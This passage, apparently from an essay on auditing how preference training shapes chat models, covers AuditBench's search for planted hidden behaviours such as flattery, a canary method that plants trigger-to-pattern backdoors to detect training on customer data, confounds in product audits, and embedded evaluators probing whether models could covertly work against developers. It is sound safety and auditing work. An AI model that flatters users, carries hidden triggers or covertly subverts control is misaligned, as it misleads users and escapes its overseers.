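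How a model was trained affected the investigator's success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and then been trained with KTO. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### How far these results apply to ordinary habits

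Ordinary symptoms, such as overlong answers, should be easier to notice than AuditBench's behaviours, because nobody trains a chat assistant to hide them. The benchmark supports this. The investigator reliably found flattery through conversation alone, since it appeared in the model's ordinary answers. Deference to mistaken users was harder to find. The investigator found it in 17 of 64 attempts with chat alone, compared with 41 of 64 when it could also read Petri's transcripts of longer conversations. A short test with single questions could easily miss that kind of sycophancy.

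Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model. A habit that emerged gradually over a long training run may be more spread out, so tools that look for traces in the activations could do worse. The investigator model was small by late 2026 standards, so a stronger one would probably find more.

The larger difference is that an AuditBench investigator succeeds by naming the behaviour, without having to explain how the model acquired it. AuditBench used supervised fine-tuning to plant flattery, so an auditor who found it and blamed strong preference training would have passed the test with the wrong diagnosis. Investigators can also misname the behaviour. One model grew steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and investigators mistook this for sycophancy even after reading summaries that described it accurately.

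In the Marks experiment, the auditors had to identify an objective that explained many separate quirks, which is closer to a cause. But the organizers didn't ask them how much training had gone into it.

### Planting a signal before training

Outside auditors can detect more if they can act before training begins. Companies often promise not to train on documents that customers upload, and *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) presents a three-step method for checking whether they keep that promise.

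1. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker, the trigger, and asks questions about them.
2. When an answer contains an odd pattern, such as a particular string of emojis, the auditor tends to give it a thumbs-up, but only if the document has the trigger.
3. After the company's next round of training, the auditor tests new documents with and without the trigger and computes

amplification = average of [log P(pattern | with trigger) − log P(pattern | without trigger)].

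If the company discarded the documents, the model could not have learned to connect the trigger with the pattern, so the amplification should be close to zero.

To test this, the researchers simulated the company. For each of two datasets, they trained 100 models with reinforcement learning, 50 on data that included the documents and 50 on data that did not. The planted examples made up 1% of the data. On the first dataset, amplification averaged only about 0.08 nats, which makes the pattern about 8% more likely when the trigger is present. That is far too little to notice in conversation, but it was enough to identify 67% of the models trained on the documents while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the others. On the second dataset, the test identified 60%. An older technique, which checks whether a model has memorized a random string, did little better than chance.

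These rates are enough to raise suspicion but not to prove a case. In the experiment, half the models had the problem being tested for, so 87% of accusations were correct. If only one company in ten broke its promise, about 43% of the test's accusations would be correct. The confidence interval for the 67% rate is also wide, from 33% to 77%.

The method has practical limits too. The signal disappeared when planted examples made up less than 0.1% of the data. To reach 1%, an auditor would have to plant roughly 300 to 1,400 examples in training sets of the sizes the researchers cite, and the company's filtering must not remove them. The auditor also needs token probabilities or, without them, a great many samples. The experiments used models of about two billion parameters.

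### Why a planted signal is easier to read than a habit

The auditor can compare the same model's answers about the same document with and without the marker, so they don't need the reference model. The marker and the pattern have no natural connection, so hardly anything except training on the planted examples could link them. Flattery is harder to audit because its starting rate is usually unknown, and imitation, verifiable rewards or a system prompt could each have produced it.

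Chen and colleagues also ask only whether the company used the documents. Answering that requires a signal that differs from zero, but estimating strength requires one whose scale is known.

In Chen and colleagues' measurements, the reward models scored the pattern about 0.5 points higher when the trigger was present, but the pattern's log-probability rose by only 17 to 23% of that amount. Under the tilting formula, the ratio of the log-probability increase to the reward difference is roughly the tilt strength, so I read a ratio of about 0.2 as a sign that these runs optimized lightly. Chen and colleagues conclude instead that reinforcement learning weakens a reward model's biases. That seems to contradict the covariance rule, under which a slight bias can become the model's usual behaviour, but a tilt strength of 10 could have turned the same bias into an obvious habit.

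An outside auditor couldn't calculate that ratio, because it requires the reward model's scores. A planted preference might still help estimate how hard the model was trained, since the auditor chooses how consistently to reward the pattern and so has some idea of the reward gap. Chen and colleagues didn't try this. The main obstacle is that the auditor doesn't know how many planted examples the company kept, so a faint trace could come from light training on all of them or hard training on a few.

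### The product and the trained weights

In guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI says that a result depends on both the model and its "harness", the surrounding setup that affects how the model uses tools and keeps track of information. The same is true of ordinary chat. An auditor can learn what users experience by testing the product as it is, but to learn what training did, the auditor has to remove or hold constant everything the product adds.

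**System prompts** are the most familiar addition. Removing Llama 2's system prompt eliminated most of its needless refusals. Developers often sell access to a model through a programming interface (API), where the auditor can leave the system prompt empty or write a new one. The auditor can roughly measure the effect of the app's instructions by asking the same questions in the app and through the API. A habit that persists under several quite different system prompts probably comes from training.

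**User memory** is easier to control. A stored profile can make a model agree more often, so the auditor should use a new account with memory turned off and start a new conversation for every question. Repeating part of the test from a second account would show whether personal information was still affecting the answers.

Filters can make a model look more cautious than it is. Some interfaces label answers that a filter has blocked, and the auditor should count those separately from refusals that the model wrote. If there is no label, the auditor can look at the wording. A filter tends to return the same sentence whatever the question, while a model usually varies its refusals or mentions the topic.

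**Routing** sends some requests to a different model, as when Opus 4.8 took over some of Claude Fable 5's tasks. Suppose the main model flatters users in 20% of its answers, and a second model, which handles 8% of requests, flatters them in 80% of its answers. The auditor will measure about 25% and attribute it to one model. Requesting a specific version through the API reduces this risk, and the auditor should record the model name returned with each answer. In an app that reports no name, two clusters of answer lengths or response times would suggest routing.

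A low sampling temperature can make a model's responses less varied, as stronger preference training can. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model opens with "Certainly" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, it does so at least 94% of the time at 0.5. An auditor who can set the temperature should use 1 for every model. Otherwise, differences in variety between two products may come from their settings.

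**Unannounced updates** can change the model during a test. OpenAI released and withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within days, so an auditor who tested one topic before the withdrawal and another after it would have compared two models without knowing it. Dated model versions help where developers offer them. Another easy precaution is to shuffle all the questions and repeat a fixed set every day, though the daily repeats detect only large changes. With 400 answers a day, a symptom that appears in 20% of answers has to move by nearly six percentage points before the auditor can distinguish the change from chance.

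### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two developers began to give outsiders access to some information that they couldn't get by chatting with a model. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive, but that it can let evaluators study the material and publish their conclusions.

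An evaluator's assignment matters as much as its access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not preference training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Details of reward models could well be sensitive for the same reason, so the public might see an audit's conclusion about over-optimization without the supporting numbers.

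OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the agreed scope, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's terms. For three of the assessors, the scope is fairly specific about which training records it covers.

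| Assessor | Question | Training records in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers? | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, the model's outputs during training, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's internal alignment tests? | Transcripts from earlier training runs |

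So the scope covers some training records, but none of the three lists includes reward models or their scores, which OpenAI used to trace the goblins. The outputs from training may include scores, but the terms don't guarantee it.

METR's assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour, but an assessor could also use the checkpoints from a single run to measure answer length, agreement with mistaken users and overall quality at each point, and see whether quality peaked before the run ended. The result would apply only to that run.

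Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the audit that comes closest to investigating what behaviour the training rewards encouraged. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, and one of their four questions is whether training gave models an incentive to subvert attempts to control them. A similar audit could test whether training gave models an incentive to flatter, but the pilot doesn't cover this.

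The access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Transluce says its six-week pilot isn't comparable. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter.

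In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Conversations with staff could matter a great deal to an audit of preference training. Much of what outsiders know about the GPT-4o update, including the unease of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, came from journalists' interviews with employees. Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.
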